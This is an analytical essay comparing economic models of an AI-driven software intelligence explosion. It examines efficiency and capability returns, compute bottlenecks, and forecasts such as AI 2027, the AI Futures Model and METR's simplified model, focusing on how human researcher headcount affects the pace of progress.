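In Tadepalli's model, progress in software does two things, each at its own rate. A 1% rise in the level of software increases AI labour by η per cent on fixed chips, which is the efficiency gain. It also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ per cent, which is the capability gain. With headcount and compute fixed, software progress keeps accelerating only if both of these hold:

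efficiency: λη > β

capability: λμ > (1−σ)β

Each condition requires a return above 1. The efficiency return, λη/β, is the number of times AI labour doubles when cumulative research input doubles. It is the r of the earlier sections, applied to running costs. The capability return, λμ/((1−σ)β), is the number of times the human ceiling doubles for the same doubling of input.

The long-run outcome depends on the lower of the two returns, on efficiency and on capability. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the company has a vast number of AI researchers, but the few tasks that people still do hold up their work. If only capability improves fast enough, AI can do nearly every task, but the company has too few AI researchers to do them, because research input can never exceed H + N.

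The ceiling is proportional to headcount, so headcount appears in neither condition. Doubling the staff doubles the ceiling at every level of software, but it does not make the ceiling rise any faster. Whether an explosion happens therefore doesn't depend on how many people a company employs.

The effect of headcount on the speed of progress, however, depends on which return is lower. If the capability return is lower, research input in the long run equals the human ceiling. Doubling the staff then doubles research input at any given level of software, and with λ at 0.6 this makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, no matter how good AI has become. If the efficiency return is lower, research input approaches AI labour alone, and the effect of headcount fades to zero.

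Tadepalli keeps headcount fixed, but it is easy to let it grow. Suppose that the efficiency return is above 1 and the capability return is below 1, so that human tasks hold back research. Software then settles at a steady growth rate:

steady growth of S = (λ/β) · growth of H / (1 − capability return)

Without AI, the growth rate would be (λ/β) times the growth of H. With AI and a capability return of 0.6, the same rate of hiring produces 2.5 times as much growth. This is the clearest case of headcount as a continuing input, because progress slows towards zero if hiring stops, even with unlimited AI researchers.

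### What the simulation implies for people

Tadepalli estimates both returns from recent trends. The efficiency return is the 1.07 discussed earlier. The capability return is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. In 200,000 simulations, the results were:

| Outcome | Share of draws | What limits research in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% | Nothing in the model |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% | The supply of AI labour |
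| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% | Tasks that need people |
| Neither holds | 7% | Both |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since the ranges only span the published evidence. The weaknesses of the efficiency estimate also affect this figure. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produces an explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth do. Counting AI labour in past research input, as in the previous section, would lower both returns, because both are calculated by dividing by the growth of that input.

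The efficiency return is the lower of the two in 80% of draws. In those draws, AI learns new tasks quickly enough that a shortage of AI labour, rather than of people, comes to limit research, so headcount affects only the early stages. In the other 20%, the tasks done by humans are the tighter limit, and the pace of research keeps scaling with the number of human researchers.

In the 37% of draws where only efficiency falls short, the number of human researchers could matter again. AI labour grows too slowly in these draws to sustain progress by itself. If hiring continued, people would eventually outnumber AI researchers and take back some of the automated tasks. This would happen as slowly as it does under the simple sum when r_cog is below 1.

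The model may also reach its long run quickly. With half of the tasks automated and 30-fold AI labour, 1% more people adds 0.90% to research input. At the central estimates, by the time efficiency has improved tenfold, under 3% of tasks need people and 1% more people adds only 0.10%. At the recent rate of progress, that tenfold improvement takes two and a half years.

### Does AI really learn the remaining tasks that fast?

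That speed depends on the capability return, which Tadepalli derives from METR's time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The calculation assumes that only length makes a task hard, and that an AI system can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer.

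It then needs to know how research hours divide between short and long tasks. Tadepalli assumes that above some length they follow a Pareto distribution, in which every doubling of task length leaves the same fraction of hours in still longer tasks. An index k describes how quickly the tail thins out. The baseline is 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The capability return is:

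capability return = k · s · growth of horizon / ((1−σ) · growth of headcount)

Here s is the share of horizon growth that comes from software rather than from more training compute. The inputs are k = 1.31, s = 0.46, horizon growth of 1.93 log points a year, σ = 0.61 and headcount growth of 0.86. Their unrounded values give 3.45.

The growth of the horizon is the more robust half of this estimate. The return is still 2.3 using the slower trend since 2019, in which the horizon doubles every 196 days. METR also finds the same doubling time at 50% and 80% reliability.

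The estimate of the Pareto index is much weaker. It comes from 96 tasks that METR paid skilled people to complete, of which only 15 took longer than four hours. A true Pareto tail has the same index wherever the measurement starts, but here the index is 0.52 for tasks over one hour, 0.73 over two hours and 1.31 over four. The longest measured task took 18.5 hours. The sample leaves out 26 of the 31 tasks in the suite that METR puts at eight hours or more, because they have no measured times. This makes the tail look thinner than it is, so k is probably too high.

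The number of tasks provides another check on k. Long tasks account for more hours each, so in a Pareto distribution the index for the number of tasks is exactly 1 higher than the index for hours. Tadepalli reports both, and for tasks over four hours the index for the number of tasks is 1.74. That implies a k of 0.74, not 1.31. With only 15 tasks, the margin of error is about 0.45 either way. The capability return drops below 1 when k is under 0.38, which is within that margin, so the data don't firmly rule out failure.

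A second dataset, GDPval, covers 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations, with times reported by the professionals who wrote the tasks. Its index for the number of tasks is 1.34, close to the baseline, but by the same reasoning the index for hours is only 0.34, which gives a capability return of 0.9. GDPval tasks are very different from AI research, so this result is more a warning than an estimate. The third dataset has the highest index, 1.87, but METR had asked its developers for tasks of at most two hours, which cuts off the long tail.

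Anthropic's automation index allows a test that doesn't use task lengths. Chan and colleagues put the share of work that Claude leads at 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August, so the share it doesn't lead shrank at a rate of about 0.70 log points a year. At the baseline values, the human-only share should shrink by 2.5 log points a year. If the share Claude doesn't lead were the right measure, and software accounted for the same fraction of its decline as in the baseline, the capability return would be about 0.96.

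That test is harsh because leading a task is a stricter standard than being able to do it, companies take time to adopt what a system can already do, and the share was rising faster at the end of the period than at the start. But METR's sample supports the same conclusion. Tasks of up to eight hours make up about 63% of its hours, and Chan and colleagues report that the best systems can do AI research tasks that take experts hours to days. If task length were the only obstacle, AI should have been leading far more than 26% of the work.

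How long human researchers remain important depends heavily on which estimate is used. The last column gives the effect of 1% more human researchers after a tenfold gain in efficiency, calculated as in the earlier exercise, starting from half of the tasks automated and 30-fold AI labour.

| Basis for how fast AI learns new tasks | Capability return | Gain in research input from 1% more people |
|---|---|---|
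| Baseline, k = 1.31 | 3.45 | 0.10% |
| Number of tasks over four hours, k = 0.74 | 1.9 | 0.50% |
| Hours in tasks over one hour, k = 0.52 | 1.4 | 0.71% |
| GDPval, k = 0.34 | 0.9 | 0.85% |
| Anthropic's automation index | 0.96 | 0.83% |

In the middle rows, the capability condition holds comfortably and an explosion remains possible, yet people still have half or more of their original influence after a tenfold improvement in AI efficiency. We can therefore infer little about how soon headcount stops mattering from the finding that efficiency is the tighter condition. Capability can improve fast enough that headcount eventually stops mattering, while the number of researchers remains the main constraint for years.

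Length may not be the only thing that makes tasks hard, and none of these figures accounts for that. METR's tasks have automatic scoring and a clear scope, and METR rates them at an average of 3.2 out of 16 for real-world messiness. Choosing a research direction, or deciding whether a surprising result is worth a month of the company's chips, may take a person only an hour, but a longer time horizon might not help AI with either. If such tasks make up 5% of research and AI never learns them, the ceiling on research input is about 2,200 times the staff's own at a σ of 0.61, but only 20 times at a σ of 0, which would speed up progress by a factor of 2.5. An explosion could start below such a ceiling, run for a while and stop. After that, only more or better people would raise the ceiling.

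## Does scarce experiment compute limit what more researchers can add?

A shortage of chips could cap research in the same way as tasks that only people can do, and it would limit human and AI researchers alike. Researchers need experiments to find out which of their ideas work, and experiments take compute. If a laboratory's chips are already busy, another thousand researchers, human or AI, may only add more untested ideas.

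Good researchers can get more from the same chips by running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones early. Sceptics accept this but expect such gains to run out. Each improvement would then take longer than the last on a fixed stock of chips, because ideas get harder to find and so require more experiments.

### Three cases

The law of motion used so far multiplies powers of labour and compute, which sets the elasticity of substitution between them to 1, as Davidson and Houlden do. A more general form leaves the elasticity open:

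R = [ α · L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α) · C^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

In this section σ is the elasticity between labour and experiment compute, not between research tasks. L and C are multiples of today's levels, so α is the weight of labour today. If AI supplies the labour and compute stays fixed, the outcome depends on σ:

- **Above 1:** labour can replace compute. Research input ends up growing in proportion to labour, and progress accelerates if r is above 1.
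- **Equal to 1:** each doubling of labour multiplies research input by 2^α. Progress accelerates if αr, the return on labour alone, is above 1.
- **Below 1:** research input can never exceed C · (1−α)^(−σ/(1−σ)), however many researchers there are.

In the last case, research input levels off near the ceiling, so each further doubling of software takes longer than the one before. Progress could keep accelerating only if β were negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. But a fixed human staff could then set off an explosion without help from AI, which makes a negative β hard to believe.

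The ceiling may be very high, however. With equal weights on labour and compute today, research input would rise as follows:

| Labour, as a multiple of today's | σ = 1 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 32 | 5.7 |

The last column is close to an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which Epoch AI researchers used to argue that compute would soon stop an explosion. Manufacturing may not be a good guide to AI research, however.

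### Two estimates with opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate for AI laboratories. Their method relies on prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers, and a laboratory that minimises its costs will respond by using more compute per researcher. The size of the response reveals σ:

growth of compute per researcher = σ × growth of (pay / price of compute)

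They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Staff numbers come from the data company PitchBook, and compute prices come from cloud rental rates. Pay comes from company accounts where these exist, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. No source gave experiment compute directly, so they set it to a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

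Whitfill and Wu first estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research labour and compute at 2.58, which means that labour replaces compute easily. When they instead used the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest models as the second input, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows.

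The two versions give different results because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If the price of compute halves relative to wages while the largest training run grows fourfold, an experiment at a fixed fraction of the largest run costs twice as much. Over the decade, laboratories spent a growing share of their research money on compute. In the first version, this means they spent more on an input that had become cheaper, which suggests that it can replace labour, while in the second they spent more on an input that had become more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

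Neither version is convincing. In the second, the number of large experiments never changes, by construction, because experiment compute is always a third of training compute. Whitfill and Wu admit that this estimate could be badly wrong. The first version has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed σ. Whitfill and Wu leaned towards the second version in an earlier draft, but do not choose between the two in the paper.

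The first result is also less stable than it looks. With data from 2020 onwards, σ is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so a value below 1 is quite possible. With a different calculation of compute prices, σ is 0.89, which would cap research input at about 325 times today's level. Whitfill and Wu call all their checks qualitatively similar, even though this one puts σ below the threshold of 1.

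Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, called these findings inconclusive in September 2026, and their survey of the evidence lists no other estimate. They would like laboratories to give teams random amounts of labour and compute. As an easier substitute, they suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

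Doubling the number of researchers is probably too small a change for that survey to work. With equal weights and a λ of 0.6, it would speed up progress by 19% if σ were 0.5 and by 26% if σ were 2.58, and no manager can tell those apart. Asking about ten times the researchers would be better, since progress would be about 1.4 times as fast with the lower σ and 2.5 times as fast with the higher one.

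### Davidson's reply

Davidson had already answered the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists' estimates of σ for other industries run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which he calculates would cap the pace of software progress at 2 to 100 times today's, even with unlimited superhuman researchers. He finds a cap below 10 times implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, so he puts σ between 0.83 and 1.

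He has good reasons to distrust the borrowed figures. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Estimates that cover longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a plentiful input. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

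Davidson argues that a σ of 0.83 would make little difference in the early stages, while labour is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution. That is true at ten times, but at a thousand times research input is only a third of what it would be with a σ of 1.

The effect on acceleration is larger still. When σ is below 1, labour's weight shrinks as labour becomes plentiful. At a σ of 0.83, it would fall from 50% to 20% after the 900-fold rise in labour that Davidson and Houlden assume when AI takes over research. Their median r of 2.4 then gives a return on labour alone of about 0.5, compared with 1.2 at a σ of 1. Progress accelerates only while this return is above 1, so it would jump about fourfold and then immediately begin to slow. Keeping the return above 1 at that point would require a σ of at least 0.95. At the top of Forethought's range for r, progress would still accelerate at a σ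 of 0.83, but only until labour had grown another tenfold.

Davidson's best argument is that research depends on the number of experiments rather than the amount of compute, and better software lets each experiment use less compute. If each doubling of software doubles both AI labour and the number of experiments that fit on the same chips, research input grows in proportion to software at any value of σ, and acceleration requires only that r is above 1.

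This depends on the compute needed per experiment falling as fast as the compute needed for AI labour. If σ is below 1, the slower-growing input eventually limits the rate of progress. If the number of experiments grew only half as fast as software, r would have to be above 2. If only experiments near the size of the largest model are informative, better software may not help at all, because a laboratory that uses its efficiency gains to train a better model also needs larger experiments.

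Davidson answers that the number of such experiments has fallen significantly over the past decade, as training runs grew faster than the supply of compute, and that progress did not slow. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because he later described the fall as slight and guessed that research labour had grown about a hundredfold over the same decade, which could have made up for having fewer experiments. But if hardware were fixed, the number of experiments would at least stop falling, because training runs could no longer grow.

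Chan and colleagues mention two ways around scarce compute, which are approaches that rely less on it and algorithmic advances that need no experiments. Davidson points out that an explosion needs only one such route to work. He defines a software intelligence explosion as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on fixed hardware, and puts the chance of one despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%.

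### How much did people contribute to past progress?

Another way to judge the importance of compute is to divide past progress among its inputs, as Greenblatt did for language models in an online discussion with Davidson and others. He estimated that algorithms improved three- to fourfold a year while research hardware grew fourfold. Staff roughly tripled each year, but he thought that falling average quality reduced this to a doubling of useful labour. Discounting for duplicated work lowered the growth in useful labour to 1.6-fold a year.

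He weighted compute and labour using guesses and small polls, which suggested that researchers would work about 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of the compute. Since 10^0.4 is about 2.5, compute gets a weight of 0.4 and labour a weight of 0.6.

Greenblatt first calculated that a doubling of labour would make algorithmic progress 2.3 times as fast, comfortably enough for an explosion. A reply showed that his result depended on measuring growth over one year rather than some other period. Dividing growth rates avoids this:

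r = ln 3.5 / (0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6) = 1.25 / 0.84 = 1.5

return on labour alone = 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9

Greenblatt accepted the correction. The result is 0.99 if algorithms improved fourfold a year, and 0.72 if having only a tenth of the compute would slow researchers threefold. He then revised another assumption, suggesting that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency may be worth about two doublings of labour because it also makes better models possible. That would raise an estimate of 0.9 to 1.8. Forethought's chain of adjustments includes the same factor of two.

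Although Greenblatt gives labour the larger weight, hiring accounts for only a third of the growth in research input (0.28 of 0.84). Hardware accounts for the rest because it grew much faster than headcount.

He also used this history to argue against a low σ. By his estimate, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and research labour by three or four. With a σ of 0.71 and equal weights today, labour's weight in 2012 would have been under 2%, so extra researchers would have been almost useless. With a σ of 0.83, it would have been about 11%. Davidson found this persuasive and moved his own estimate of σ closer to 1. The argument is weaker if the scarce input is large experiments, since their number has changed far less than the amount of compute.

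### If compute is the limit

Suppose a shortage of chips already limits research, so that labour has a weight of only 0.1 today. Doubling the staff would then speed up progress by 4%, compared with 23% under Forethought's weight of 0.5. A weight of 0.1 would also mean that most past progress came from buying hardware. The same low weight would apply to AI researchers, so a 900-fold rise in labour would make progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

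OpenAI's spending suggests that it finds researchers valuable even when compute is scarce. It reportedly spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Labour's share of that total is about 40%, a little above the third that Ho and Whitfill use.

More plausibly, labour matters now and will matter less as it becomes plentiful. If so, people would keep most of their influence while AI does only part of the research. In the earlier example, AI can do half of the tasks and its labour is worth 30 times the staff's. Total labour is then five times what people could supply alone, and adding 1% more people raises research input by 0.45% if σ between labour and compute is 1, or by 0.38% if σ is 0.83.

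Once AI can do nearly everything, human and AI labour both lose their value. If σ is below 1 and the compute needed per experiment doesn't fall, software growth settles at r times the growth rate of experiment compute, and stops if that compute stops growing. Hiring more researchers would not restart it. Even a shortage of people for the last human-only tasks would slow progress little, because more labour would add little. Tadepalli leaves out this compute limit, so the half of his simulations in which nothing holds back research show only what happens to labour.

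A researcher, human or AI, who finds a way to learn the same thing from an experiment a tenth of the size is an exception, because that discovery adds to effective compute rather than to labour and so raises the ceiling. If it worked for every experiment, the ceiling would be ten times higher.

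## How do forecasting models treat staff while research is only partly automated?

A model that starts when AI takes over all research can leave people out. A forecast that starts today has to cover the years in which people and AI work together, and only a few, such as Davidson and Houlden's gradual boost, do so without a variable for headcount. Forecasters have made very different choices about whether to include the number of researchers as a variable, how fast it grows, how it combines with AI labour, and when, if ever, it stops affecting the result.

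### Tasks and budgets

Tom Davidson's 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, splits research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson estimated how much more effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) AI would need to go from doing 20% of the tasks to doing all of them. People do the tasks AI can't yet do, until AI can do them all.

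With Davidson's chosen settings, the model's median date for AI that can do almost everything was 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he expected, and the newer data move the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The data account for the entire shift of about ten years, and the model's treatment of human researchers did not change.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) builds on Davidson's model and covers the whole economy. In *GATE*, investment of part of the economy's output drives software research, and better software does not directly supply more research labour. This money pays for researchers, among other things, so the model needs no separate forecast of their number. Users can change how strongly AI and human inputs depend on each other, and what full automation requires. With its median settings, the model predicts that AI able to do almost everything will arrive in 2034.

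Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who wrote the takeoff supplement to AI 2027, prefer Davidson's version, in which better software feeds directly back into research. They also object that, by default, software in GATE can improve at most 10,000-fold (about 13 doublings), compared with 10^12-fold (about 40 doublings) in Davidson's model. GATE's lower limit would end an explosion early regardless of how the model counted people.

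### Human years as the unit of progress

Kokotajlo and Lifland measure progress in years of human work. They start from the superhuman coder, their term for an AI that outperforms the best human programmer, and assume it arrives in March 2027. They estimate how long people would need to reach each further milestone with a fixed number of researchers, fixed hardware and no help from AI. Then they divide each estimate by the speed-up from AI.

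| Step | Years for people alone | Speed-up at start and end | Years with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| From superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.3 |
| From there to an AI researcher vastly better than any person | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.3 |
| From there to AI vastly better than people at every cognitive task | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 |

These are medians, and the 80% range for the 95 years runs from 2.4 years to a million. The 4 years leave out a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. Since the speed-up grows exponentially during each step, the division takes this form:

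years with AI = years for people alone × (1/start − 1/end) / ln(end/start)

For the middle step, that is 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln 10, or 0.30.

The 19 years come from a rule about cumulative research. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that people would need 10 years of research at the 2025 rate to build an AI that matches their company's median researcher, and 5 more to match its best, a 1.5-fold increase in total research. They define the next milestone as twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median, so it needs two more 1.5-fold increases, from 15 years of research to about 34. If matching the best researcher had taken 10 more years instead of 5, the same rule would give 60 years instead of 19.

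Counting research in years requires assuming a fixed staff. If the staff doubled every year and nobody duplicated anyone's work, people would complete those 19 years of research in less than four. But the assumption has little effect on the forecast, because the whole step takes a third of a year with AI's help, which is too short for hiring to add much.

The forecast defines the speed-up by comparing a company using AI with one that has none, and it assumes that the second company's staff keeps growing at its past rate instead of staying fixed. A footnote explains that if the definition used each company's actual staff, a company that dismissed researchers whom AI had made obsolete would show a much larger speed-up, although its AI was no better. The forecast describes its definition as the least bad solution. The growing and fixed baselines differ only slightly over the forecast's single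 year. At OpenAI's 2.3-fold growth in staff, and with Forethought's exponent of 0.3, the growing staff would be working about 28% faster than the fixed one by the end of the year.

AI 2027 uses human headcount as a unit of measurement. From the superhuman researcher onwards, AI supplies all the labour, but Kokotajlo and Lifland still express the remaining progress in years of human work.

They also answer the objection that tasks AI cannot speed up limit the pace of research, so that if such tasks take 10% of researchers' time, research can become at most ten times as fast. They reply that better choices of experiment would yield more progress from the same amount of slow work. They asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was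 6.25 times. Eight friends are a poor sample, but the reply holds for slow tasks whose number depends on good judgement. It does not apply to tasks that every improvement requires, such as a person's approval.

### A separate forecast for staff

The AI Futures Model replaced that method in December 2025. It forecasts the leading company's compute and human labour separately. The AI Futures Project assumes that growth in both will slow over time, partly because of limits on chip production, investment, energy and recruiting.

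The model also separates people's work into coding and research taste, which means choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. For coding, human labour and AI agents combine task by task. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) puts the elasticity of substitution between coding tasks at about 0.33, so the tasks left to people hold back the rest quite severely. The elasticity between labour and compute is about 0.87.

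The AI Futures Project's 2026 update defines its first milestone, the Automated Coder, as AI for which the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than give up using AI for coding. Human coders can still matter at that point, because the definition only compares AI alone with people alone, and the two together can do far more than either. In the median case, AI makes coding 32 times as productive by then. Taken literally, a company whose AI only just passed the test would lose nearly all of that gain if it dismissed its engineers. They would be concentrating on the few tasks that AI does worst, and their value would fade as AI improved at those.

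Human researchers stop contributing entirely only when AI also matches the best of them in research taste. Even then, progress need not accelerate. The AI Futures Project calculated how long each successive doubling of AI's effect on research would take with no more compute and no further gains in coding. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, but doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations.

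Earlier versions set the model's starting conditions as if people alone were producing the current pace of progress. The 2026 update corrected this because the AI Futures Project now thinks AI already contributes noticeably. The old assumption understated how fast effective compute was growing, so each gain in effective compute seemed to bring more capability than it did. When the model simulated a future in which AI speeds up research, its forecast dates were therefore too early.

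The update also introduced a simpler way to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive, based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. Kokotajlo puts uplift at 2 today and at 20 for the Automated Coder, and expects the excess over 1 to double every five months. The excess would then grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Headcount cancels out because uplift is a ratio, and it matters only in the full model, where hiring affects how fast effective compute grows.

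The five-month doubling time is partly a judgement. Surveys of Anthropic's staff put uplift at 1.25 with one model and 4 with another seven months later, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this because the later model was unusually strong and because other forecasters he respects expect slower growth. The surveys are also hard to compare, since the first covered only the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent and the second polled staff more broadly.

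### People as the permanent limit

Thomas Kwa of METR reduced the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model to eight. In his version, people work only on the tasks that AI can't do, and there is no substitution between tasks. In the notation used here, research input is:

R = (H / (1−m))^α · C^(1−α)

Kwa's model leaves out the number of AI researchers because Kwa assumes that AI is always fast enough at the tasks it can do. Once AI can do 99% of the tasks, the staff spend 100 times as long on each remaining task. The automated share m rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows but never reaches 100%, so some tasks always need people.

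Kwa assumes that m was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which implies an uplift of 1.33 to 2. He also assumes that headcount doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year, while compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. His ranges are 0.12 to 0.35 for α, 0.8 to 1 for λ and 0.3 to 1 for β. He describes these as educated guesses.

At the midpoints of those ranges, doubling the staff in Kwa's model makes software progress about 16% faster, whether AI can do 30% of the tasks or 99.9%. If human and AI labour are simply added together, the same doubling has almost no effect once AI labour is plentiful. Hiring is still a minor source of growth in Kwa's model. By a rough calculation, it accounts for about a sixth of the steady growth rate when staff double every year, and about 4% when staff grow by 10% a year. Compute accounts for the rest.

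Kwa's median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032, and most simulations show 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. His assumptions rule out a software intelligence explosion, so none of this growth comes from one. With staff and compute fixed, progress could accelerate only if λ times α, multiplied by the speed of automation, exceeded β. The speed of automation is the percentage fall in the human-only share of tasks for each 1% increase in effective compute. It is at most 0.67 in Kwa's range, so the product is at most 0.23, while β is at least 0.3. He chose these assumptions to be conservative, and he presents the model as a forecast of when automation arrives, not of what follows.

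### Several fields of research at once

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, drop the assumption that only software improves. They model a network of research sectors in which automation strengthens two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one sector speeds up research in the others. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

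In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of research in other sectors, and within six years growth reaches a singularity, a point at which the equations give infinite output. Growth can therefore explode in the model while people still do nearly all the research outside software.

A simplified example with two sectors shows why 5% can matter. Suppose AI labour is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip quality. AI does all the software research, which has a return of 0.9, so software could not sustain an explosion by itself. In chip research, a 1% rise in AI labour raises research input by 0.05%. The return there is 5, which is what Bloom and colleagues' β of 0.2 implies. A doubling of AI labour then leads to:

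software: 0.9 doublings

chips: 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 doublings

Together they double AI labour 1.15 times, which is more than once, so growth accelerates. Hiring more chip researchers would still speed up growth, but it would accelerate without any hiring. This is not a software intelligence explosion, because chips improve too. The example also ignores the time needed to build factories for better chips.

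The example also assumes an elasticity of 1 between research tasks. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, automating 5% of chip research could raise research input by at most 14%, however much AI labour was available, and the extra feedback would soon fade. Davidson and colleagues reply that such bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. Their result then depends on the automated share rising from 5%, and how fast it would rise is an open question, as it is in software.

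### AI labour only

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes the opposite simplification to Kwa's. He sets research labour equal to compute multiplied by AI's efficiency and notes that this counts only AI labour, so human staff are absent from the start. He mentions that a mixture of human and AI labour is possible but slightly more complicated, and refers readers to Davidson and Houlden.

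His main concern is whether growth reaches a singularity. Suppose that the pace of improvement depends only on the current level of AI, A, through some function f(A). The time needed to reach infinity is then:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from today's level to infinity

There is a singularity only if this total is finite. The formula can also be applied to staff, though Ord does not do so. If human labour simply adds to AI labour, it raises f at the beginning but barely changes it later, so it does not affect whether the total is finite. With Forethought's median values and no ceiling on software, a staff that does half of the research at the start brings the singularity forward by only about 1%. If people keep doing essential tasks, as in Kwa's equation, headcount multiplies f at every level of AI. Doubling headcount would then shorten the total time by about 19%, using Forethought's exponent of 0.3.

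Ord also shows that a singularity is impossible unless the time for each pass through the feedback loop shrinks towards zero. If a step such as a safety review always takes a person a week, a singularity is therefore impossible however much AI labour is available. Hiring more reviewers would help only if it kept shortening that step.

### The answers side by side

| Model | Where people enter | Growth of staff | Combination with AI labour | When people drop out |
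|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | Within research spending | Depends on research investment | Adjustable by the user | Adjustable by the user |
| AI 2027 | As the unit for measuring progress | None in the human-only years, past trend in the speed-up | AI multiplies the pace of people alone | At the superhuman researcher |
| AI Futures Project | A separate forecast | Slows over time | Task by task for coding | When AI also matches the best human research taste |
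| METR | A separate forecast | Doubles yearly to 2029, then 10% a year | People limit all research | Never |
| Davidson and colleagues | In tasks that AI does not do | Output pays for more research | AI does all software research and 5% elsewhere | In software only |
| Ord | Nowhere | None | AI labour only | From the start |

### Which differences change the forecasts

The AI Futures Project's original AI 2027 timelines model put the superhuman coder in January 2027, and its new model's median case puts it in December 2031. The project attributes about two of the five years to a smaller effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder arrives. The old model implicitly set β to zero, so AI that doubled the pace of research would have permanently doubled the growth rate of software. Updated estimates of other parameters account for about a year, and counting experiment compute as an input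 accounts for about another. The last year comes from slower growth in compute and staff together, so slower staff growth accounts for less than a year of the shift.

Kwa found much the same at METR by varying one parameter at a time. A higher β and slower automation delay 99% automation the most. Labour's share of research input has only a modest effect, because compute and labour boosted by automation are both growing quickly.

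How a model handles the last few tasks matters more for what happens after that. In the AI Futures Model, the automation curve for coding levels off at 105%, so AI eventually passes 100% and can do all of the coding. Kwa considers that figure somewhat arbitrary and has his own curve level off at 100%. If the two curves were otherwise identical, coding would be fully automated in the AI Futures Model when 95% of research was automated in Kwa's. People in the AI Futures Model would then contribute only research taste, until AI matched the best of them at that too. In Kwa's model, they would still set the pace of all research.

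While research is only partly automated, the two approaches are more similar than they look. In Kwa's model, uplift is 1/(1−m), and with his S-shaped curve the excess over 1 grows as a fixed power of effective compute. The excess therefore grows exponentially when effective compute does, as in Kokotajlo's extrapolation, but the two differ in how fast it grows. At the growth rates Kwa assumes for 2026, with software efficiency rising fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, the excess doubles about every nine months at the midpoint of his range for automation speed. At the fastest speed he allows, it doubles in just under five months, which is Kokotajlo's central estimate. Going from an uplift of 2 to one of 20 takes 21 months at Kokotajlo's rate and more than three years at Kwa's midpoint. Repeated measurements of uplift inside the laboratories could show within a year or two which rate is more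 accurate.

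## What would freezing human headcount change?

A company could stop adding researchers, dismiss some of them, or try to do without them entirely. If it only stops adding researchers, it keeps its current staff and loses only future hires, so the effect is small at first. If it dismisses some, most of the slowdown comes on the first day. If it removes everyone, the loss could range from a few hours of progress to all of it, depending on whether AI can do every research task.

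### The freeze inside the definition

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute. The growth rate must rise as software improves. Tadepalli also defines a software intelligence explosion with human labour and compute fixed. A hiring freeze is therefore part of the hypothesis. A company whose progress speeds up while its staff doubles every year has not yet shown that AI could sustain the acceleration.

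A constant staff of a thousand human researchers could still do essential work throughout a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues use a separate term, R&D automatability, for AI that can make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at equal cost. Even then, they note, people might keep their research jobs because companies adopt AI slowly or because regulations require human researchers.

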